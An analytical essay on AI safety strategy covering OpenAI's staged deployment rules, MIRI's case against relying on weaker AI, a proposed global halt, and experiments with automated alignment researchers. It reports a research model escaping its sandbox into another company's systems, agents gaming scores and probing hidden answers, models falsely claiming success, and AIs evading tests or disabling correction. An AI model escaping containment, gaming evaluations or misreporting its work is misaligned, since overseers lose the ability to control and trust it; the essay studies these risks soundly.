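Public release may now come too late to give warning of the most serious faults, because companies use their strongest systems internally first. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems, because AI agents now handled much of that work. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed human help at least once. But agents that do this much work inside a company can cause harm long before they are released to the public.

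A model can do harm even before staff use it for ordinary work. In July an OpenAI research model, which the company never planned to release, broke out of its isolated environment during a security test and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable.

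OpenAI's rules have been applying controls at earlier stages. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model whose dangerous abilities reach the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards comes before each move. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details:

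| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet access during training | Containment and monitoring, because the company says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor, filters against cyber and biological misuse, and continued monitoring |
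| Release | A much larger range of users and tasks, including people who want to cause harm | More safety tests, automated attacks on the model's defences and published results, with outside testing for the most capable models |

Before the company's staff use a system, some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and others recreate real coding work that staff have done. Before release, reviewers also review the warnings that monitoring produced during staff use, which is in effect the first round of iterative deployment.

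The move to staff use may be more dangerous than the move to release. Release exposes a model to far more people, but staff use gives it access to the code and machines that OpenAI uses to build and run its AI. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Yet under the rules, outside testing comes after staff use, just before release. The company's own Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them, but the framework lets OpenAI's leadership reject the group's advice.

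A company can find faults by studying a model internally, but this gives society no time to adapt, and decision-makers get evidence only if the company shares it. OpenAI has started to share such evidence. In September 2026 it published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will investigate and disclose such cases. Disclosure can inform governments without exposing anyone to the model, but governments have to rely on the company to find problems and describe them fairly. Outside evaluators could check whether it does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

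OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes an even earlier check. The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument of the kind other dangerous industries use, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

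### Rivals, lasting harm and commercial pressure

A popular product attracts investors and competitors, so releasing it can bring the last step closer. In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of release and said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and downsides shifted. It also argued that it had done its best safety work with its most capable models, and that safety progress needed to speed up relative to capability progress.

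That ratio is a good test of a release. Suppose the last step carries a 30 per cent risk and safety research is cutting it at a rate of 50 per cent a year. A release that brings superintelligence three months closer takes away three months of research, which would have lowered the risk to about 26.5 per cent. Ignoring the small risk of living through those three months, the release is worth it only if its lessons lower the risk by at least the same 3.5 percentage points. The GPT-4o update surely didn't teach that much, but as an update to an existing product, it probably didn't speed up the race much either. The first release of ChatGPT is more likely to have done a lot of both, though nobody has measured either effect. A company can fairly reply that rivals would have released something similar soon afterwards, so its own release took away less research time. That reply weakens as the company's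 lead grows.

Some harms, such as a growing dependence on an AI's advice, appear too slowly for a quick rollback to help. Others are irreversible from the start. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take back the copies people have downloaded. OpenAI's answer is to restrict release as risks grow. It might limit a model to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed while keeping the AI itself private. It already reserves some advanced abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for vetted experts. Restricting release limits the harm, but developers also learn less, because a few hundred vetted experts will discover fewer surprises than the public would.

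It is also unclear whether safety sets the pace of releases. Fortune (2025) reports Brundage's complaint that OpenAI's 2025 account inclines the company to release models unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. The GPT-4o decision fits this complaint, because OpenAI released a model that users liked despite testers' doubts. Advocates can answer that bad releases also hurt a company commercially, and that OpenAI paused frontier training in 2026 (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). But the pause came after a model had escaped. Customers are also good at punishing faults they can see, but a system that pleased them while hiding a worse fault would sell very well.

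### When holding back causes a jump

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that many of the company's staff thought it was safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. If AGI came early, there would be less spare computing power (a smaller "overhang") for a sudden leap. Eckersley and Sandberg gave a similar reason for preferring brain emulation to arrive while computers are slow.

Whether holding back leads to a jump depends on what people hold back and how they stop. Suppose the computing power used for the largest training run triples every year and a new model appears every six months. Each model then uses about 1.7 times as much computing power as the last. Now suppose developers hold back for two years:

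| What happens during and after the two years | Size of the jump | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops, chips keep accumulating, and the limit vanishes overnight | 9 times | None |
| Training stops, chip growth slows to 1.5 times a year, and the limit vanishes overnight | 2.25 times | About 15 months |
| Training stops, then the limit rises by 1.7 times every six months | 1.7 times per model | Two years |
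| Training continues and only release stops | None for developers, 9 times for the public | None for developers, up to two years for the public |

The first case is the worst, because people lose the experience they would have had with the intermediate models and gain no time before the most powerful one. It requires a stock of chips that keeps growing, developers who can quickly use all of it for training, and a limit that collapses instead of easing. Continued growth in the stock is doubtful if companies can't use the new chips to train better models, although customers of existing models might still pay for the chips. Quickly using the whole stock is only partly realistic, since a training run nine times larger than any before it would bring engineering problems that force some intermediate steps.

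In the second case, the jump is only a little larger than a normal step, and superintelligence does come later. A company that releases steadily uses up the available computing power, but its sales also help finance the next, larger supply of chips. OpenAI's argument includes only the first of these effects.

Training methods are harder to restrict than chips. Researchers can keep using small experiments to find better ways to train models, and all of those improvements could take effect at once when large training runs resume. A pause that covers chips but not research might therefore still end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

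In the last case, developers train AI systems without releasing them. Using chips as they arrive still prevents a computing overhang, so the overhang argument supports building in small steps but not releasing the system built at each step. But keeping these systems private creates a gap between what developers have and what the public has seen, and only release or detailed disclosure can close it.

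One company holding back alone is unlikely to create a global overhang, because its rivals will keep using their chips. The danger arises mainly when everybody stops together. A treaty could reduce it by limiting chip production as well as training, and by specifying in advance how the limits will rise when the pause ends. OpenAI has moved towards coordinated restraint, and in its 2026 plans it wants an international body that would let the world slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up.

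## The case that an AI stage cannot make the last step safe

Advocates of AI stages disagree about how to take the steps, but they all expect work on weaker systems to make the last step safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think this work won't make it safe enough. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

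MIRI and its allies argue that the last step is about as dangerous after an AI stage as it would be on the direct route. If they are right, the stage only adds its own risks. They give three arguments, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### Only one try

Today's AI systems can't overpower humanity, whatever they are trying to do, but at some point a system may be able to. Yudkowsky and Soares call the time up to that point "Before" and the time after it "After". Researchers need methods that work After, but they can test them only Before.

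An AI that can take over has a choice that no earlier system had. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing a colleague's fitness to be dictator of a country by making him mock dictator of a town. He would know that the townspeople were watching and could still refuse him the real job. Researchers could try to fool an AI into thinking it could seize power, but this would only test an AI weak enough to be fooled.

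A small experiment shows how testing can miss a wrong goal. *IABIED Book Review* recounts that in 2022 researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. In training, the goal of reaching the end and the goal of getting the coin had led to the same behaviour, so more tests with the coin at the end would not have shown which one the AI had learned. The researchers could find out by moving the coin, but nobody can safely give an AI the power to take over to find out whether it would.

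In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares the problem to launching space probes. NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked and built up during eleven months of weightlessness. Its engineers had experience with earlier probes, could test in vacuum chambers, and knew all the relevant physics. Yudkowsky accepts that this helped, but it wasn't enough, and AI developers understand their systems far less well.

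Carlsmith argues in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that having only one critical try doesn't make failure likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but that is so unlikely that nobody worries. People also sometimes succeed at very hard things the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where mistakes do little harm. The alarming claim, that nobody can learn enough from AI systems that are safe to test, needs its own defence, and most advocates of AI stages deny it.

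Readers who debated Yudkowsky's essay similarly concluded that both sides agree some learning carries over but disagree about how much. Yudkowsky's analogies can't settle that. One of them is the Maginot Line, fortifications that France built using the lessons of the First World War, which failed to stop the German invasion of 1940. But a reader pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked.

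Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a moment when a single AI could take over. People might prevent it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. But they would probably need other powerful AIs to do so, and those AIs might be able to take over together. Even AIs that never coordinated could all grab power during the same war or disaster. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over, but expects it to be harder to ensure that no group of AIs can.

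Yudkowsky replies that having AIs police each other is another scheme that gets only one try. That is true, but a scheme that fails only if many AIs turn on humanity together may still be safer than relying on a single AI.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) disputes another premise, that a misaligned system can't be repaired. It argues that even if developers can't solve alignment, they might catch a misaligned model and correct it. Yudkowsky's example of what can go wrong is the Viking 1 lander, whose software NASA could update by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA never regained contact. A misaligned AI could likewise disable the means of correcting it, and might do so deliberately. Still, Viking 1 had by then been working on Mars for six years, so while its loss is a good reason not to rely on repairs, it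 gives little reason to think that a first try will fail.

### Whether any AI is both useful and safe

Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe in Carlsmith's "sweet spot", where AI is already useful for safety research but can't yet overpower humanity. They argue that an AI no better than human researchers would fail at alignment, as humans have so far. They think an AI that could succeed would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust one before solving alignment.

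*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that people who work on alignment directly tend to conclude that they need to understand intelligence itself much better, and that scientists have made little progress on that in seventy years. It adds that an AI that could make such progress would also be clever enough to deceive its supervisors.

Bensinger and colleagues argue that we should expect an AI to become more dangerous as it becomes more useful. Long, difficult projects keep running into unexpected obstacles, so an AI that completes them has to be good at finding ways round them. If it has the wrong goal, people who try to correct it or switch it off are obstacles too, and the persistence that makes it a good researcher would make it hard to control.

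*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (Clymer, 2025) argues that the first useful AI need only be trustworthy on research tasks that would take a human expert about a year, and does not have to be smarter than every genius. Developers could ask it to build a system they can trust with two-year tasks. This would start the chain that advocates of automated researchers hope for, in which each generation has to oversee only a slightly stronger successor.

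A weaker system could oversee a stronger one in at least two ways. Many one-year systems could jointly grade the work of a single two-year system. Or the weaker system could test the stronger one on hard questions with answers the weaker system already has, such as forecasts of past events that the stronger system has never seen.

Clymer also expects the sheer amount of AI labor to help. Ten thousand copies of an excellent researcher, running at ten times human speed, would do 50,000 years of work in six months. But each copy would have only five years to think, which may be too little if alignment depends on a long series of discoveries that each build on the last. Clymer concedes this is plausible and suggests the AI systems could arrange a short pause to gain more time.

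Clymer's chain still has to start with an AI that people can trust. Readers objected that building an AI people can trust with a year of alignment research would already solve most of the problem. One noted that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Automatic checks can catch an AI that has tampered with a programming test, but they can't show whether a change to an AI has made it more obedient or better at avoiding oversight.

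Clymer answers that the first system would be doing the kind of work it was trained on, with no new powers, so its developers would have no special reason to expect it to turn on them. He still thinks whether it would scheme could go either way. This seems right, and the argument is then about systems that developers can study before anyone builds a superintelligence.

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Boaz Barak objects that the book treats any AI as either too weak to matter or too dangerous to trust. Anthropic's work on automated researchers suggests that usefulness comes in degrees, since these systems can already help fix some well-understood alignment failures. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the failures nobody understands are the ones that matter.

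MIRI's governance researchers are a little less certain than the book. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that automated alignment research "might work" if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are today, but they still call it an irresponsible gamble.

Even a dangerous stage can lower total risk, as the break-even condition showed, if the direct route is bad enough and the stage makes the last step somewhat safer. MIRI's pessimism about the direct route is therefore a reason to accept some very risky AI stages if the direct route is the only alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a global halt, which they think is much safer than either the direct route or an AI stage.

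### Whether people would recognise a solution

Even if an AI found a way to align superintelligence, people would still have to tell its solution from a wrong one. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, doubts that they could. Wentworth compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink. A client who doesn't understand the work can't ask for the right thing or tell an expert from someone who is confident but incompetent.

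Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan the model proposed. A colleague examines the model's internals and finds no attempt to deceive, so their boss trusts the answer. But the model was only predicting what text usually follows such a question, and its answer had nothing to do with the plan. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this one.

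Worst of all, the client doesn't notice the failure. Trial and error works only when people can see the errors, so this problem would undermine any stage whose main benefit is learning. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about developers who send an AI's plan back whenever they find a flaw. Eventually the plan may become too complicated for them to find the remaining flaws.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post replies, as Leike would, that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it, so people who can't solve a problem can sometimes judge a solution. Otherwise, the reviewer argues, someone who solved alignment could never convince anybody else. But the reviewer thinks outsourcing could work only for a cautious developer who examined each proposal for a long time and had strong protection against deception. A reckless company might just ask its AI for a plan and follow it.

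Checking also has to be very reliable if most proposals are wrong. Suppose one proposal in twenty is right, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the right ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the approved proposals would be right. If the AI had learned to make bad proposals persuasive, so that reviewers approved half of them, the share would fall to about 9 per cent. Leike's idea of choosing the best of a million proposals needs much better reviewers than these.

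Carlsmith's plan, also set out in a talk on automating alignment, is to start with work that people can check. This depends on some alignment research being easier to judge than the rest. Other sciences also need ways to check AI research, so companies have a commercial reason to develop them. Carlsmith warns that these methods might arrive too late, after AI has begun to improve very quickly.

Another reply is that, with Clymer's chain, people have to judge only the first generation's work. This makes the problem smaller, but an error they miss could still pass down the chain.

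Bensinger and colleagues also apply the recognition argument to institutions. Even a well-funded crash programme would need a leader who could identify the right experts among many people with reasons to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas. An international project would have the same trouble; Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* that alchemists who work together still can't turn lead into gold.

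### The critics' own stage

Yudkowsky and Soares propose their own stage, in which governments would halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere and biotechnology would make some people much more intelligent. Those people would then work on alignment for years or decades. Emulation is another way to enhance people, but Yudkowsky and Soares put more hope in biology.

*Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that enhanced humans would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, so they would not have the alien motives of a machine. Researchers a step or two beyond Einstein might also learn to notice their own wishful thinking, until they could tell whether a plan would work. Enhancement is meant to solve the recognition problem in the time the halt provides.

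The enhanced researchers would have a better understanding of the superintelligence they were building, but they would still have only one try, and nobody could fully test it. They might also seize power. To guard against this, Yudkowsky and Soares would choose altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in well-designed institutions. Yudkowsky and Soares are also very uncertain whether the biotechnology will work, and want people to explore other options during the halt.

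*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues briefly for human intelligence amplification (HIA). Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make humanity safer. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. The argument is more convincing during a halt, because otherwise smarter people could also build dangerous AI sooner.

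Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement for such a halt, led by the United States and China. It would:

- ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models used in 2025
- require approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10^22 operations
- keep any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities
- ban research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to enforce

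The research ban is necessary because better methods would gradually make the limit on training less effective. The computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a system that now takes a thousand times the permitted amount would fit under the limit in a little over six years. If the research ban slowed the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.3, that would take about 26 years.

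Entering this stage is probably less dangerous than entering any of the others, since it doesn't involve creating a new kind of mind. The main risks of entering it are political. For instance, countries might go beyond sanctions to stop a violator, or a government might use the monitoring system to control its citizens. The bigger problem is how long the halt has to last. If scientists enhanced embryos instead of adults, it would take about twenty years just for the first researchers to grow up.

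To apply the break-even condition, suppose the halt lasts thirty years, entering it carries a 1 per cent risk, and other dangers add Binder's 0.1 per cent a year. If the halt breaks down, somebody builds superintelligence in a hurry, at a higher risk than on the direct route.

| Direct route | Last step if the halt breaks down | Last step if the halt holds | Highest acceptable chance of breakdown |
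|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 10% | 94% |
| 90% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| 30% | 45% | 10% | 49% |
| 30% | 45% | 20% | 29% |

Someone as pessimistic as MIRI's leaders should support a halt even if it will very probably fail and the enhanced researchers have only a 50 per cent chance of success. Someone who puts the direct risk at 30 per cent would need much better enforcement to support one. In the third row, the yearly chance of a breakdown must stay below about 2.2 per cent for three decades. For an optimist who puts the direct risk at 5 per cent, a halt this long could barely help, because the entry risk and the other dangers add up to about 4 per cent.

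Few people, inside or outside MIRI, think enforcement would be easy. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, sells some of the key technology for making them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* that supply won't stay this concentrated. They also accept, in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, that somebody would eventually find a more efficient way to build AI or get round the ban, so the halt needs an end.

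Scher and colleagues would consider ending it once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and experts agreed on how to align a superintelligence. Ordinary politicians would have to decide whether that had happened, perhaps by relying on people much smarter than they are. The recognition problem would remain, though it would be smaller than with an AI's proposal because enhanced humans are easier to trust.

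The halt may also be harder to begin now than when Scher and colleagues designed it. They wanted it to start before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that governments would need to control how people use existing systems as well as how they train new ones. By August 2026 Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI development.

MIRI's more modest request is for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop frontier development if governments choose to. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the world lacked both the political will for a halt and a way to verify one, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

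### The case for not waiting

Some people would skip intermediate stages for the opposite reason, because they think waiting does too much harm. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If an aligned superintelligence could cure most diseases and stop ageing, delaying it would cause many of those deaths. The delay would also prolong the danger from wars, pandemics and anything else a superintelligence might prevent.

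This cost can easily outweigh a moderate gain in safety. About a quarter of the people alive now would die during a thirty-year halt. If the direct route carries a 30 per cent risk, each person alive now has a 70 per cent chance of reaching a future with superintelligent medicine. For the halt to improve that chance on average, it would have to cut the risk of the last step below about 7 per cent, even if nothing else went wrong. If the direct risk is 90 per cent, cutting it to about 87 per cent would be enough. Counting the lives lost to delay therefore weakens MIRI's case only slightly if MIRI is right about the danger.

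The argument against waiting also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom's 2026 case for an early launch gives great weight to people now alive. Two decades earlier, he calculated that if future generations also count, reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years.

Finally, the argument rests on the assumption that superintelligence would save most of these people soon after it arrived, and that nothing less advanced would. But medical progress could continue during a halt. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI and building specialised systems, some of which could help develop new treatments. The more of these people those systems could save, the fewer would die because of the halt.

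## Whether lessons from one stage hold at the next

The risk of the last step, s, depends on how much of what people learn from weaker AI systems still applies to stronger ones. If the lessons hold, s falls as research accumulates; otherwise, the stage only adds its own risks.

The outcome could also be worse than that, because people act on what they think they have learned. In the earlier case, the risk of the last step starts at 30 per cent and the hazard is 2 per cent a year. Researchers who believe they are cutting the risk at a rate of 50 per cent a year will leave the intermediate stage after about four years, thinking the risk has fallen to 3.8 per cent. If the true rate is 15 per cent a year, the risk will actually be about 16 per cent, and they should have stayed another two years.

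That mistake still leaves the last step safer than it was at the start. But false confidence makes it more dangerous than the direct route when people drop precautions they would otherwise have kept. Suppose sound research would cut a 30 per cent risk to 15 per cent, while a convincing wrong answer would raise it to 60 per cent by leading people to give a superintelligence powers they would have withheld. The research then does harm on average if more than one answer in three is wrong. Believing a wrong answer makes little difference to a company that was going to build superintelligence anyway without precautions, but it could be catastrophic for a government deciding whether to end a halt.

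### Experiments with AI researchers

AI agents have already done some alignment research, and the results give early evidence of how well lessons from one stage hold at the next. One experiment concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The teacher stands for humans, and the student for an AI more capable than they are.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Both had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher was often wrong, so the student had to learn from its labels without copying its mistakes.

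The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered". The score is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on the correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and a student trained on the correct answers is right 80 per cent of the time, a student that reaches 70 per cent has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

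Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace, shared its findings and code with the others, and could submit any number of answers for scoring. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague idea to start from. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points quickly settled on similar ideas, and their score was only almost three times the human one.

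The methods worked unevenly on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 when the models had to check mathematical answers and 0.47 when they had to check code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that their way of getting judgements from the larger model was too crude, and they tested only one method. But they also found that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given, so a method works elsewhere only if the same peculiarities are present.

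The agents cheated as well. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some discovered hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score went up. Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries, but admit that they had not predicted the tricks and that the agents found new ones after each repair. Some of the shortcuts also passed tests on harder problems than the agents had practised on. A method can therefore transfer to a new test and still be the wrong lesson if both tests have the same flaw.

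In August, Chen and colleagues tried a wider range of problems. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, and had Claude Opus 4.8 agents design ways to train them out of small open models. A method scored well only if it improved results on several tests at once, and the researchers rejected any method that made the model noticeably less capable. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't generalise.

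The agents' best methods beat the best proposals from 28 experienced human researchers. But the comparison was uneven because each human had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Monitoring software detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of the agents' 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

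One of their experiments comes close to a single step in the chain of AI generations that advocates hope for. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit. The released version, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

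This is evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. But the two models were almost equal in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that graded its work. Humans had also picked the ten failures in advance. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning, which a more capable successor would probably go through.

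### Errors that reviewers miss

In all these experiments, people could measure success. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider what happens when people can't. They argue that the plan could end in catastrophe even if the first AIs used as researchers are not scheming.

In one version of the chain of generations, humans and many copies of the current agent study its successor before anyone deploys it. They combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the successor is not scheming. If that chance is high enough, the successor joins the research staff and helps to assess the next agent, and people do less of the work with each round. Each assessment must also cover whether anyone will be able to judge the new agent's research, because the next assessment will depend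 on that research.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that people might wrongly believe they have aligned the next agent. The plan might also fail openly because nobody finds a way to align it, but then people would at least know they had a problem.

Some research tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria. Others are "fuzzy", meaning that reasonable experts can disagree about whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task may still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they couldn't write down a rule for doing so. Tasks are dangerous when their criteria are unclear and human judgement is systematically wrong.

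Alignment research has many tasks like this. Since nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the network, or weaker models deliberately made misaligned. Someone must then decide what the results imply about the powerful AI, choose which lines of research to pursue, and combine hundreds of results into a single estimate of risk.

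Other sciences have the same difficulty and usually overcome it by testing their ideas repeatedly. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's relativity led them to abandon it. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test conclusively. It may not work at all for a safety assessment if, as MIRI argues, people get only one try.

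Human alignment researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AIs doing the same work to be harder to catch. Some will be unlike anything a person would do. An agent might put its test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. The AIs will also produce far more work than anyone can read carefully, and in time may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

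The most serious problem is probably that training can remove the errors reviewers notice and leave many of the ones they miss. Suppose a batch of research contains 90 glaring errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of the glaring errors but only 20 per cent of the subtle ones. On average, they find 87.5 errors and miss 12.5. Now suppose the developers train the AI to avoid what reviewers object to, until only the subtle errors are left. Reviewers then find an average of two errors per batch and miss eight. The research looks nearly perfect because the number of errors they find has fallen by 98 per cent, but the number they miss has fallen by only about a third.

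A falling error rate is therefore hard to interpret. Bowkis and colleagues point out that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 per cent of the time. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This suggests that the kinds of cheating testers know how to detect have become less common, but it is weaker evidence that other kinds have.

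One of the two main ideas for training AI to do research that people can't grade is to train it on similar tasks that they can grade, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better one. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the model will learn from poor measures. Checking whether the skill carried over also requires a way to grade the hard task. Anthropic similarly hopes that a weak-to-strong supervision method that works in many fields could let people train AI to evaluate research that they can't reliably evaluate themselves.

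The other idea is to split a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, the human judge might only have to settle one small point. This helps if the small points are easier, but some will still require difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one. Bowkis and colleagues also think that no existing scheme has a good way to combine the answers when they depend on each other.

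They don't estimate how often undetected errors would occur, and their argument doesn't show that the plan must fail. Some of these errors would also occur on the direct route, since companies already use AI in their safety research, and people in a hurry would have less time to find them. Their argument is therefore a better reason to distrust the assurances from an AI stage than to skip the stage.

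### Evidence that shares a flaw

Even if every piece of research is correct, people can combine the pieces wrongly. Suppose researchers run five tests on a new model, and each test would miss a dangerous fault 20 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it only 0.03 per cent of the time. If they share a flaw, such as being easy for a model to recognise as tests, all five could miss it up to 20 per cent of the time.

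Whether the tests fail independently or together greatly affects how confident people should be in a model that passes. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the model has the fault, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. Passing all five tests lowers that chance to about 1 in 7,000 if they fail independently, but only to about 8 per cent if they fail together.

In practice nobody will be sure whether the tests are independent or share a flaw. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they share one, the model that passed still has a nearly 0.9 per cent chance of having the fault. That is over 60 times higher than if the tests were known to be independent, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a shared flaw, so running fifty more tests of the same kind would hardly change it. One extra test without the flaw would reduce it to less than 0.2 per cent, even if that test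 was no more reliable than the others.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by the same AI agent, each with evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming. Counted as independent evidence, the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how models acquire their personalities, and if that theory is wrong, they are closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

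Automated research is especially prone to shared errors because copies of an agent have the same weights and training, so they probably have the same blind spots. Human reviewers also share biases, and a whole field can share an assumption without noticing. Some dependencies between papers are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others involve a whole group of papers and don't show up when a reviewer compares any two of them.

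The dependencies can also change from one generation to the next, which matters most for the last step. Suppose much of the evidence assumes that a model can't influence its own training. That may be true of every model so far. If the next model can, all the results that relied on the assumption fail at once, even though they were correct when published and had seemed independent.

Engineers who write safety cases for other dangerous systems have some tools for tracking which pieces of evidence depend on which, such as diagrams. Relying on fewer, better experiments would also help, because it leaves fewer dependencies to track. But if an AI agent chooses those experiments, people have to trust its judgement about what matters.

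### Why success in mathematics is a poor guide

In 2026 AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. This doesn't necessarily mean they can do reliable alignment research, because people check whether alignment research is right in a different way from how they check proofs.

Bowkis and colleagues use proving a mathematical result as an example of a task with clear criteria. Computers checked many of this year's AI proofs. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so the proof's persuasiveness and its author's honesty don't affect the result. People still need to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that is usually much easier than following the proof. AI systems working without a checker have written convincing but false proofs.

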